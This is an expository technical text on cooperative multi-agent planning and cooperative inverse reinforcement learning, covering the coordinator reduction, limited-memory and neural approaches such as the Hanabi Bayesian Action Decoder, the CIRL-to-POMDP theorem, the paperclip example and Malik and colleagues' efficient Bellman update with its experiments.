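So far, a fixed protocol has determined what the agents share. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) also let the agents choose what to share. At each step, a protocol may first share some information automatically. Each agent then chooses what else from its private history to share with the whole team, and after that the agents choose their ordinary actions. The team maximizes its total reward minus any communication costs.

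This problem is intractable in general, so Liu and colleagues concentrate on quasi-classical teams. In such a team, if one agent's action affects what another agent later knows, the second agent also knows everything the first knew when it acted. Signaling then has no purpose, because the receiver already has the information behind the signal. The flag game isn't quasi-classical. The human's action affects what the robot sees, but the robot never learns θ. (The game is easy anyway because it is tiny.)

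Extra communication can destroy the quasi-classical property. If an agent reveals an action but not the observation it was based on, its teammates know something that depends on information they don't have, as the robot does after seeing a flag. Liu and colleagues give conditions that prevent such problems and show that violating them can make planning intractable again.

When the conditions hold, the problem can be converted into one where the shared belief doesn't depend on the rules the agents have been following. In several examples, planning and learning then take quasi-polynomial time. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the agents least need to interpret one another's actions, and it doesn't cover general signaling problems.

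### Agents with limited memory

Summaries of common information don't help a team that has none, so for such teams Sinha and colleagues instead limit each agent's private memory to a fixed number of states. At each step, the agent's rule takes the current observation and memory state and produces, possibly at random, an action and the next memory state.

Suppose an agent has two observations, two memory states and two actions. Its rule covers four situations, and in each it can choose one of four pairs of action and next memory state. That makes 4⁴ = 256 deterministic rules per step, however long the problem lasts. Over ten steps there are about 10²⁴ policies, far fewer than for the agent above that remembered everything.

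Their algorithm doesn't search all of these. It improves one agent's policy at a time by dynamic programming, using the risk-seeking early rounds described earlier. It also moves each policy only part of the way toward the agent's best reply. A full move would make the policies deterministic after the first round, so the team might never reach some situations, and the search would have no basis for improving the policies there.

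The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the Dec-POMDP. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, and the best policy with limited memory may be worse than the best one with full memory. In tests on standard problems, the algorithm came close to the best known results on several, and it did better with more memory states. These results are encouraging for teams with no common information, but they don't guarantee that the algorithm will find the best policy.

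### Planning only from the current belief

Dynamic programming computes prescriptions for every shared belief that might arise, whereas the online search by Zhang and colleagues plans only from the team's current one. Its tree alternates between prescriptions and the data that the agents might share next. Each simulation follows one path through the tree, and each node records how many simulations have visited it and their average payoff. At each node, the program selects prescriptions by their average payoff plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

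The search converges if the shared belief is exact. It saves work by skipping beliefs that never arise, but at each belief that does arise, its tree still has a branch for every combination of prescriptions. With the 6,561 combinations in the second example above, 6,561 simulations would try each combination only once at the first step.

### A network that outputs prescriptions

A neural network can choose a prescription without comparing all of them. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They give limited hints about color or number and try to play the cards in the right order. Because hints are scarce, good players also draw conclusions from which actions their teammates choose.

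The network plays the part of the coordinator. Each turn has four stages:

1. The network takes in the shared belief and the other public information. For each possible private observation, it produces a probability for every action.
2. The program draws one action for each private observation, which gives a deterministic prescription. All players use the same random seed, so they all know the result.
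3. The player whose turn it is applies the prescription to what she sees.
4. Everyone observes her action and updates the shared belief, discarding sampled hands for which the prescription would have produced a different action.

This method avoids the long list of prescriptions by treating each private observation separately. With eight private observations and four actions, there are 65,536 prescriptions, but the network needs to produce only 8 × 4 = 32 probabilities. It can still represent any single prescription by giving probability 1 to the action that prescription chooses for each observation.

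It can't represent every mixture of prescriptions, though. In the flag game with b = 1/2, for example, "flag on 1" and "flag on 0" are both worth 10.5. A network that hasn't yet converged to one of them may assign flagging a probability of 1/2 for each value of θ. It then draws all four of the human's rules equally often, including "always work" and "always flag". Even if the robot knows which rule was drawn and replies as well as possible, the average payoff is only 8.

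Drawing whole deterministic prescriptions also resolves a conflict between learning and communication. A learner needs to try different actions, but a signal is useful only if the receiver knows what it means. The prescription varies from one attempt to the next, but once the program has drawn it, everyone knows how to interpret the action.

In two-player Hanabi the program scored 24.174 out of 25 on average, a record at the time and about 9 points more than the best earlier learning agents. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards had a best known score of 24.9. Foerster and colleagues also found that interpreting actions left 40% less uncertainty about the hands than using only the literal content of the hints. These results are good evidence that a coordinator can work in problems much too large for exact planning.

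The program isn't guaranteed to be close to optimal. To keep the belief manageable, it stores separate probabilities for each card, treating the cards as independent even though a card in one hand can't also be in another. It also estimates the belief update from random samples.

### Learning without a model

The hardness theorem concerns planning, where the planner knows every transition, observation and reward probability and only has to compute. A learner has to discover these probabilities from experience, which doesn't make the remaining computation any easier. Planning hardness therefore limits what a learner can achieve with any amount of data, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

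The methods above differ in how much information about the problem they require. The limited-memory algorithm uses the full model. The online search doesn't need explicit probabilities if it has a simulator to generate the next state, observations and reward. The Hanabi program learns its strategy from play but uses the known rules of the game to update its belief. Liu and Zhang's learning algorithm starts without a model. The experience and computation it needs have quasi-polynomial bounds, but only under their assumptions about sharing and observability.

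Mao and colleagues tested what a simple learner can do without such a guarantee. Each agent used a small recurrent neural network to summarize its history and a second network to choose actions. They compared this with a learner that kept only the last four steps, with a centralized learner (an earlier version of the oSARSA algorithm described above), and with the feature-based HSVI planner, which knows the model. The payoffs at the longest horizons they report were:

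| Problem and horizon | Learned summary | Last four steps | Centralized learner | Planner with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid, 10 steps | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.69 | 4.68 |
| Tiger, 7 steps | 0.85 | 1.89 | 2.25 | 9.99 |
| Box-pushing, 7 steps | 106.76 | 143.53 | 155.21 | 156.42 |

The learned summary beats the four-step memory only on the grid. On the tiger problem, it scores 4.58 over 3 steps and less over 7, even though the planner's payoff nearly doubles. Mao and colleagues didn't measure ε or δ for their networks, so we can't use their error bound to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the summary and how much from poor learning.

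They also describe a maze in which a short memory must fail. Two agents have to meet, and every place looks the same to them. The first should go right seven times and then turn, so it only needs to count its moves. If it remembers just four steps, it can't tell the last few squares of the corridor apart. It gets stuck at the end if it always goes right, whereas turning at random wastes time but eventually takes it around the corner.

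The earlier argument that a team never needs random prescriptions assumes that an agent can plan a separate choice for every time step. That assumption fails in the maze, where an agent that has lost count has to treat different situations alike and may do better by acting at random. A learner rarely knows the exact belief, so Mao and colleagues allow random prescriptions throughout.

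## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an instance

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model, CIRL, for a robot that should help a person without knowing at the outset what she wants. One agent knows a single quantity that the other doesn't, and that quantity never changes. The coordinator's problem grows fastest when agents keep collecting private information, and in CIRL neither agent does.

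The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an algorithm watches someone act, assumes that she acts well by her own standards, and infers her reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with relying on IRL alone. First, the robot shouldn't adopt the human's reward as if it were in her place. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want coffee for itself. Second, watching her make coffee efficiently is a poor way for the robot to learn, and she would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare supplies. CIRL therefore treats the human and the robot as players who share the human's reward. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, but an optimal joint policy can include both because either can raise the payoff.

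### The game

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set S of world states
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and one for the robot, Aᴿ
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The game starts with a world state and θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the world state and choose actions at the same time. They then see each other's actions and receive the reward, and the world moves to its next state.

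The robot receives the reward without being able to read it, since otherwise it could work out θ from the numbers. Its policy πᴿ maps the history of world states and actions to an action. The human's policy πᴴ takes the same history together with θ. An optimal policy pair maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

The flag game is a small CIRL game. Its world state records only whether it is the human's turn, the robot's turn or the end of the game, and only the player whose turn it is has any influence.

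### Matching the game to the coordinator

Each part of the coordinator's problem has a counterpart here:

| Coordinator's problem | CIRL game |
|---|---|
| Common information | The world states so far and both players' past actions |
| Human's private information | θ |
| Robot's private information | None |
| Human's prescription | A rule δ that maps each θ to an action |
| Robot's prescription | An action aᴿ |
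| New observation | The human's action and the next world state |
| Hidden state | The pair (s, θ) |
| Shared belief | The current s and a probability b(θ) for each θ |

CIRL almost exactly fits the control-sharing model with local and common states described earlier, which Nayyar and colleagues treat as a special case of their own model. The world state is the common state, θ is the human's local state, and the robot has no local state.

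Suppose the coordinator prescribes δ and aᴿ, then sees the human take action aᴴ and the world move to s′. The new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × 1[δ(θ) = aᴴ] × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the middle factor is 1 if the rule prescribes the observed action for that θ, and 0 otherwise. The last factor doesn't contain θ, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. After the start, the human's actions are therefore the only evidence about θ. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, who use the newer name "assistance games", call it a distinctive feature of these games that belief changes depend on the human's entire policy. It does set them apart from single-agent POMDPs, but teams that signal generally share it.

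Ordinary IRL amounts to fixing δ in advance. The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, so the coordinator chooses only aᴿ. The human is then part of the environment, as in a 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as a forerunner. In CIRL, the coordinator also chooses δ, so the human can have a reason to teach.

### Theorem 1: a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states

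Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP has the same expected discounted reward.

The proof, in the paper's appendix, constructs the POMDP from the table above. The hidden state (s, θ) has initial distribution P₀. When the coordinator chooses (δ, aᴿ), the reward is R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ), the next world state s′ is drawn from T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ), and θ stays the same. What happens next depends only on the current pair (s, θ) and the coordinator's choice, as a POMDP requires.

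Now take any policy pair (πᴴ, πᴿ), and let h be the history of world states and actions. The coordinator has seen h, so it can choose

δ(θ) = πᴴ(h, θ) for every θ, and aᴿ = πᴿ(h).

Conversely, the two players can carry out any coordinator policy. Both have seen h, so each can compute the pair (δ, aᴿ) that the coordinator would choose given h. The robot then takes aᴿ, and the human takes the action that δ assigns to her θ.

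In both directions, the same θ and the same history lead to the same actions, so the expected rewards are equal, as in the general proof. The theorem as stated covers only the step from the team to the coordinator. The converse matters just as much, because without it the coordinator's best policy might be one no team could carry out.

The appendix covers all this in a few lines, and one reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought the proof was either wrong or unclear. According to NeurIPS's page of reviews for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reviewer doubted that the robot could simulate the coordinator, whose choices include a rule for the human. But the robot can compute that rule without knowing θ, because only the human, who knows θ, has to apply it. In the flag game with b = 0.4, the robot knows before the human moves that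 her rule is "flag on 1". The proof does assume that both players simulate the same coordinator.

### Corollary 1: the robot's belief is enough

Corollary 1 says that some optimal policy pair has the form

aᴴ = gᴴ(s, b, θ) and aᴿ = gᴿ(s, b),

where b is the robot's belief about θ. Neither player needs the rest of the history.

This follows from the standard result that some optimal policy in a POMDP depends only on the belief over hidden states. The coordinator can see s, so it is uncertain only about θ. The robot has seen exactly what the coordinator has seen, so the two have the same belief about θ. Theorem 1 then turns the coordinator's policy into one policy for each player. If the game has a deadline, the policies may also depend on the number of steps left, unless the world state includes it.

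This is the theorem of Nayyar and colleagues about optimal joint policies, in the case where the human's private information is θ and the robot has none. The human already knows θ, but her policy still needs b so that she can predict how the robot will respond. In the flag game, she also uses b to decide which value of θ to flag.

### Few hidden states, many actions

After a hundred steps, the human and the robot have both seen the same hundred world states and two hundred actions, so θ is still the only thing she knows that the robot doesn't. With 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator's problem has 1,000 states at every step. Since the coordinator can see the world state, it only has to track 10 probabilities, one for each value of θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also includes private histories, which grow with every step.

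The coordinator's list of actions is a different matter. Because the human's rule must cover every θ, the coordinator chooses among

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

combinations at each step. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a human and a robot who cook together. At each step, each can prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. Only the human knows whether the meal should be a sandwich or tomato soup. She has 4² = 16 rules, and the robot has four actions, so the coordinator has 64 choices. (The thesis prints 32, which seems to be a slip.) With ten recipes instead of two, it would have about 4.2 million.

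Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduced problem as exponentially easier than a general Dec-POMDP, but warn that POMDPs are themselves hard and that this one has a much larger action space. That seems fair, because the reduction removes the growth over time but not the growth with |Θ|.

Even a single round, in which the human acts and an assistant then responds to her action, can be hard to optimize. If θ has ten possible values and the human and assistant each have four actions, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million, policy pairs. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated rounds of this kind in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They prove that no algorithm using polynomial time per round can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best fixed pair's reward in the long run. The proof assumes that the complexity classes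 RP and NP differ, as most theorists believe.

### Paperclips and staples

In apprenticeship learning, a human demonstrates a task and a robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. The robot gets no new evidence about θ during deployment, so it should maximize its expected reward under the belief it formed during learning. If the reward is linear in θ, this means acting as though θ equaled its mean under that belief.

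"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a two-move game in which a human and then a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. The human makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Two staples earn 2(1 − θ), one of each earns 1, and two paperclips earn 2θ. A human who acts as if she were alone therefore makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At 1/2 the three choices tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

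A robot that expects this behavior and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. Making 90 staples then earns 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for making 50 of each item and 22.5 for making 90 paperclips. By symmetry, the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which earns 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of either item.

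Now suppose the human takes these responses into account. Her two items decide the whole output:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Two staples are better than one of each if 92(1 − θ) > 51, which means θ < 41/92, or about 0.446. Two paperclips are better if 92θ > 51, which means θ > 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these thresholds she should make one of each. If θ is 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers her own contribution from 1.02 to 1 but raises the robot's from 45.9 to 50.

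The robot has no reason to change its responses to this new rule. Two staples now imply a mean θ of about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better reply, and one of each still implies a mean of 1/2. So neither player can gain by changing policy alone, though that doesn't by itself make the pair best for the team. But the robot has only 3³ = 27 possible reply rules, and pairing each one with the human's best response confirms that no other pair does better.

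The expected rewards are easy to compute. If the human acts as if alone, the total is 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger value averages 3/4, so the expected reward is 69. The optimal human earns the same outside the two thresholds. Between them, her advantage rises in a straight line from 0 to 5 at θ = 1/2 and then falls back to 0. The area of this triangle is ½ × 10/92 × 5 = 25/92, so her expected reward is

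69 + 25/92 ≈ 69.27.

The gain is less than 0.4%, so the example shows that acting like an expert can be suboptimal, but not that the team loses much by it. Even if the robot could see θ, though, the team would average only 69 + 5/18, or about 69.28, so the human's signal recovers almost all of what the team loses because the robot doesn't know θ.

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the result depends on giving the human and the robot different abilities. In this example it does, because if the human had the robot's three options, her best choice when acting alone would always be the robot's best choice too, and the robot could copy her.

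### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that different abilities aren't necessary in general, using an experiment where the demonstrator and the robot can make the same moves. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steers the robot around a grid, starting from the center, while the robot learns. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself.

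The reward depends on 3 or 10 features, each based on the robot's distance from a particular point. θ is the list of weights on these features, and each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot estimates the weights by maximum-entropy IRL, which treats high-reward paths as more likely but allows for mistakes.

One simulated human is an expert who collects as much reward as possible. The other is an instructor who approximates the best response to the robot's learning method. If φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along a path τ, and φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see on average from someone with weights θ, she chooses the path that maximizes

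φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she collects. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets their relative weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on the same 500 random values of θ for each number of features. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, where lower is better throughout:

| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructor, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructor, 10 features |
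|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The second measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the paths that are likely under the estimated rewards with those that are likely under the true rewards. The instructor did significantly better on all three measures. With ten features, she reduced the regret by almost three quarters but the error in the inferred rewards by only 13%. The robot evidently learned what it needed for the task without learning θ accurately.

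An illustrated run suggests why. The expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond that area's location. The instructor visits both high-reward areas.

In a follow-up experiment that varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, the instructor's regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. If the robot expects perfect behavior, many values of θ may predict the same path, in which case the human can't use that path to show the robot which of them is correct.

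These are large effects, but both demonstrators were programs, and two reviewers asked for evidence from real data or practical use. Another wondered whether the expert did badly only because she gave a single demonstration. That seems quite possible, since starting from several places might have shown the robot much more of the map. The experiment also kept the robot's learning method fixed, so it measured only the benefit of improving the human's side and didn't compute the optimal pair that a coordinator would choose.

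### Four assumptions behind the match

The match between CIRL and the coordinator's problem is exact because of four assumptions:

- Both players know the same prior P₀.
- θ is fixed, and the human knows it completely.
- Each player sees the other's actions.
- The robot has no private observations.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the prior and let θ change every round, following a sequence that is set before play but has no known distribution. The assistant sees the reward after each round, unlike the robot in CIRL. Dropping the prior is a more serious change than letting θ vary, because without a prior the coordinator has no belief to update. A changing θ needn't cause trouble by itself, because Nayyar and colleagues allow local states to change with known probabilities, and the hidden state is still a pair (s, θ) if the human always sees the current θ.

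Hadfield-Menell's thesis also studies a human who doesn't know θ. A robot repeatedly chooses among several options, and the human tells it which to try while she is still finding out which is best. If she learns from results that the robot can't see, her private information grows, and so does the hidden state. If she never learned anything more about her own reward, the hidden state would not grow, because θ could stand for what she knows, with each reward replaced by its expected value given that knowledge.

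*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops the last two assumptions, with players who have private observations and who may act simultaneously without seeing each other's actions. The private observations do more damage, since the human can then no longer be sure what the robot believes. Unseen actions alone would leave the hidden state unchanged, provided both players still saw the world state and followed deterministic rules. The human's past actions would then follow from θ and the common information, so they wouldn't add to what she knows privately. The belief update would become

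b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ),

and the robot would have to infer θ from the effects of her actions, which usually reveal less than the actions themselves.

Other variants keep all four assumptions. Lazarski and Fisac let the human act first at each step, so the coordinator chooses δ, sees her action and then chooses aᴿ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) allow a human who doesn't always choose her best action. They avoid listing her rules by computing how she would respond to each of the robot's plans.

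## Replacing the human's rule with her best reply

The coordinator has so many choices in a CIRL game because they include every rule the human could follow. Malik and colleagues showed that a solver can find an optimal policy pair without listing these rules. Given what the robot might do, the solver works out the human's best reply separately for each value of θ.

This works because the human knows θ and everything the robot knows. If she also knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, then choosing her best action means solving an ordinary MDP.

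### Conditional plans and α-vectors

A conditional plan σ for the robot has two parts: an action aᴿ to take now, and a mapping v that assigns another conditional plan to each thing the robot might see next. The plan depends on what the robot sees rather than on what it believes. In the cooking game, the robot might prepare meat now, then prepare bread if the human has just prepared bread, tomatoes if she has prepared tomatoes, and do nothing if she has prepared meat.

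The α-vector of a plan lists the expected total reward from following it, with one number α_σ(s, θ) for each world state and each θ. In world state s with belief b, the plan is worth

Σ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ),

with the sum over θ. This is linear in b, and the optimal value is again the highest of these linear functions. A standard POMDP method called value iteration builds the vectors backwards from the last step and discards plans that aren't best at any belief.

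In the coordinator's original problem, the solver needs a separate vector for every combination of a robot plan and a human rule. Malik and colleagues replace the rule with a maximum:

α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_v(s′, θ) ].

The sum runs over s′, and α_v is the vector of the plan that the robot moves to after seeing aᴴ and s′. The expression in brackets is the human's action value, or Q-value, which is the expected total reward if she takes aᴴ now and chooses her best actions later, while the robot follows σ. Malik and colleagues write the equation for rewards that don't depend on the current actions, so their reward term is outside the maximum.

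### Why the shortcut loses nothing

In the flag game, the payoff from the human working when θ = 0 depended on what her rule prescribed for θ = 1, but only because of how the robot responds. Changing her action for one value of θ changes what her actions reveal, which changes the robot's best guess. A conditional plan removes this dependence by fixing the robot's response to each action in advance.

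With σ settled, a human rule δ is worth

Σ b(θ) Q(s, δ(θ), σ; θ).

Each δ(θ) appears in only one term of the sum, so the best rule picks the best action in each term. The solver then compares the robot's plans, each paired with the human's best reply. The best of these pairs is the best pair overall, because an optimal pair contains a best reply to the robot's plan.

The same argument works at every step, because the later vectors already include the human's best later actions. Malik and colleagues use this argument to prove that the new update preserves optimality. They also show that it reduces the computation for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

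The flag game has four robot plans to check, one for each of the robot's reply rules:

| Robot's plan | Human's best reply if θ = 0 | Human's best reply if θ = 1 | α-vector | Value at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | Work | Work | (11, 1) | 11 − 10b |
| Always guess 1 | Work | Work | (1, 11) | 1 + 10b |
| Flag means 1 | Work | Flag | (11, 10) | 11 − b |
| Flag means 0 | Flag | Work | (10, 11) | 10 + b |

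For example, if a flag means 1 and θ is 1, working earns 1 and flagging earns 10, so she flags. The highest of the four lines is V(b) = max(11 − b, 10 + b), the value the coordinator found. The calculation also gives the human's optimal rule, and never uses Bayes' rule.

The new method saves little computation in a game this small. But if θ had ten possible values and each player still had two actions, there would be 2¹⁰ × 4 = 4,096 policy pairs, while the new method would need only 4 × 10 × 2 = 80 action values.

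### The robot's plans are still a problem

The shortcut removes the human's rules from the search, but not the robot's plans. In the earlier one-round example, with ten values of θ and four actions per agent, the search drops from 268 million policy pairs to 4⁴ = 256 reply tables for the robot, and evaluating each table requires computing 40 action values. The number of tables still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

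Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same reduction to prove that finding even a nearly optimal table is hard. Suppose the human has k signals with no other effect, and each robot action satisfies some goals but not others. Choosing a reply table then means choosing up to k robot actions, and the human gets what she wants if at least one of them satisfies her goal. The best table covers the most goals. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, which is the source of the 63% limit mentioned earlier.

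The limit is also achievable. Adding a robot action to the table helps less when the table already covers more goals, a property called submodularity. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to build an efficient algorithm that guarantees about 63% of the best pair's reward in the long run.

A similar separation works in larger teams whose information forms a hierarchy. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which each player sees everything that the player below sees, such as a line of automated vehicles that pass their data backwards. The planner can choose actions one player at a time, separately for each history, and still find the optimum. In a CIRL game, the robot is at the bottom of the hierarchy and the human at the top. If the robot had private observations, the human would have to plan from a belief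 about what it had seen, and the simple maximum in the new update would no longer be enough.

### The 2018 experiments

Malik and colleagues tested the update on versions of the cooking game in which each player can add one unit of an ingredient per step and the team earns 1 for the recipe the human wants. The robot starts with equal probabilities for all the recipes. With two ingredients, exact value iteration took the following times:

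| Recipes | Standard update, seconds | New update, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.307 |

Going from two recipes to three only triples the number of human rules, from 9 to 27, but it made the standard solver 89 times slower. The slowdown from the extra rules probably compounds, since each step builds new plans out of those from the step after it. With three ingredients, the standard solver hadn't finished after two hours. The new one took five seconds.

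Two approximate solvers also improved. One of them, point-based value iteration, computes plans only for a sample of beliefs. After an hour, its standard and new versions both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, with three or four ingredients. With five, the standard version scored 0, while the new one still reached 0.9025, as it did with six and seven. The maximum is below 1 apparently because the meal takes two steps and each step of delay reduces the value by 5% (0.95² = 0.9025). In a test with four recipes, the new version scored 0.679, which would correspond to making about three of them correctly, and the standard version scored 0.451, which would correspond to about two.

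The other solver, POMCP, searches a tree of possible futures by random simulation. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the new version averaged 0.631, compared with 0.429 for the standard version and 0.511 for a variant designed for teams. This comparison is less convincing than the others because results varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 0.221 for the new version. The advantage was clearer with six or seven ingredients, where only the new version solved the game within 30,000 simulations.

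In a second test, a human and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover around a 5 × 5 grid to collect rocks whose value only the human knew. The two older tree searches ran out of memory when the rover could move more than one square per turn. The new one took under two hours to solve the game with two moves per turn for each player.

These were large improvements for 2018, and one of the cooking games had about 10¹⁰ states, but the games had very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work generally considered about ten values of θ or fewer. Its game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

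Laidlaw and colleagues reach this scale without computing the human's best reply. They train a model to imitate human players, hold it fixed, and then train an assistant to respond to it. Working alone, the simulated human completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, 79.8% was completed, and the human needed only 158 actions. Because the human model is fixed, this method finds a good assistant for people who behave like the model, rather than an optimal pair.

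### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) took two terms from research on how people teach and communicate. A human is pedagogic if she considers how her actions will affect the robot's belief, and therefore the help she will get. A robot is pragmatic if it interprets her actions assuming that she is pedagogic. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone, as in ordinary IRL.

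A human who flags on 1 in the flag game is being pedagogic, and a robot that takes a flag to mean 1 is being pragmatic. If the human acted as if she were alone, she would always work, so a literal robot would learn nothing from seeing her do so.

Malik and colleagues found similar behavior in the cooking game. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would make little sense if she were alone. But with only two steps, the team can prepare at most four units. Soup needs all four, so a human who wanted it couldn't wait, and the robot can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich. Preparing bread would help with the sandwich, but it would also be a sensible start on soup, so the robot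 couldn't tell which she wanted.

The optimal pairs always made the right meal. When the human acted as if alone and the robot was literal, the team failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with 12 people, each of whom cooked with a pragmatic robot and a literal one. Averaged over all the tasks, the difference in success rates was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), but the pragmatic robot did significantly better in the hardest task, which had five recipes. Ten participants preferred it. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. This suggests some people teach without much prompting, but the evidence is weak because ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds, the tasks lasted only two steps, and the experimenters had told everyone which robot was programmed to treat their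 actions as teaching.

### A human who makes mistakes

An optimal pair assumes that the human never chooses a worse action by mistake. Fisac and colleagues relax this with the Boltzmann model, in which she chooses each action with probability

π(aᴴ) ∝ exp(β Q(aᴴ)).

The parameter β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action. For any β above 0, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

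Malik and colleagues build this into their update by replacing the maximum over her actions with an average weighted by the probability that she takes each one. Any model of mistakes works as long as her probabilities depend only on her action values. For instance, she might choose the best action 99% of the time and otherwise act at random. The method of Fisac and colleagues covers only the Boltzmann model and approximates the robot's belief with a grid of points.

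In the flag game with b = 0.4, suppose the robot's plan is "flag means 1". When θ is 0, working is worth 11 to the team and flagging is worth 0. When θ is 1, working is worth 1 and flagging is worth 10. A human with β = 0.5 takes the better action about 99% of the time in both cases, and the expected payoff falls only from 10.6 to 10.53. With β = 0.1, she takes the better action 75% of the time when θ is 0 and 71% when θ is 1, and the expected payoff falls to 7.91.

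With β = 0.1 and b below about 0.25, the robot does better to always guess 0, because most flags would be mistakes. Just above that point, at b = 0.255, "flag means 1" is worth 8.04 and "always guess 0" is worth 7.97, so the method picks "flag means 1". But after a flag, the probability that θ = 1 is only 0.494, so the robot would then prefer to guess 0. The plan is worthwhile because it gives the human a stronger reason to choose carefully, which works only if the robot sticks to the plan. This problem doesn't arise with a perfectly rational human, because in an optimal pair the robot's response is also its best one after she has acted.

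Fisac and colleagues tested pragmatic robots in a cooking game with four recipes. The table shows how often the team made the right meal:

| Human's reliability | Human acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human is too erratic for teaching to help much. At β = 5, the pedagogic pair does much better than a pair whose human is perfectly rational but acts as if alone. Malik and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in their own four-recipe game. When the robot's model of the human was correct, the team succeeded 97% of the time with a noisy pedagogic human and 48% with a noisy human who acted as if alone.

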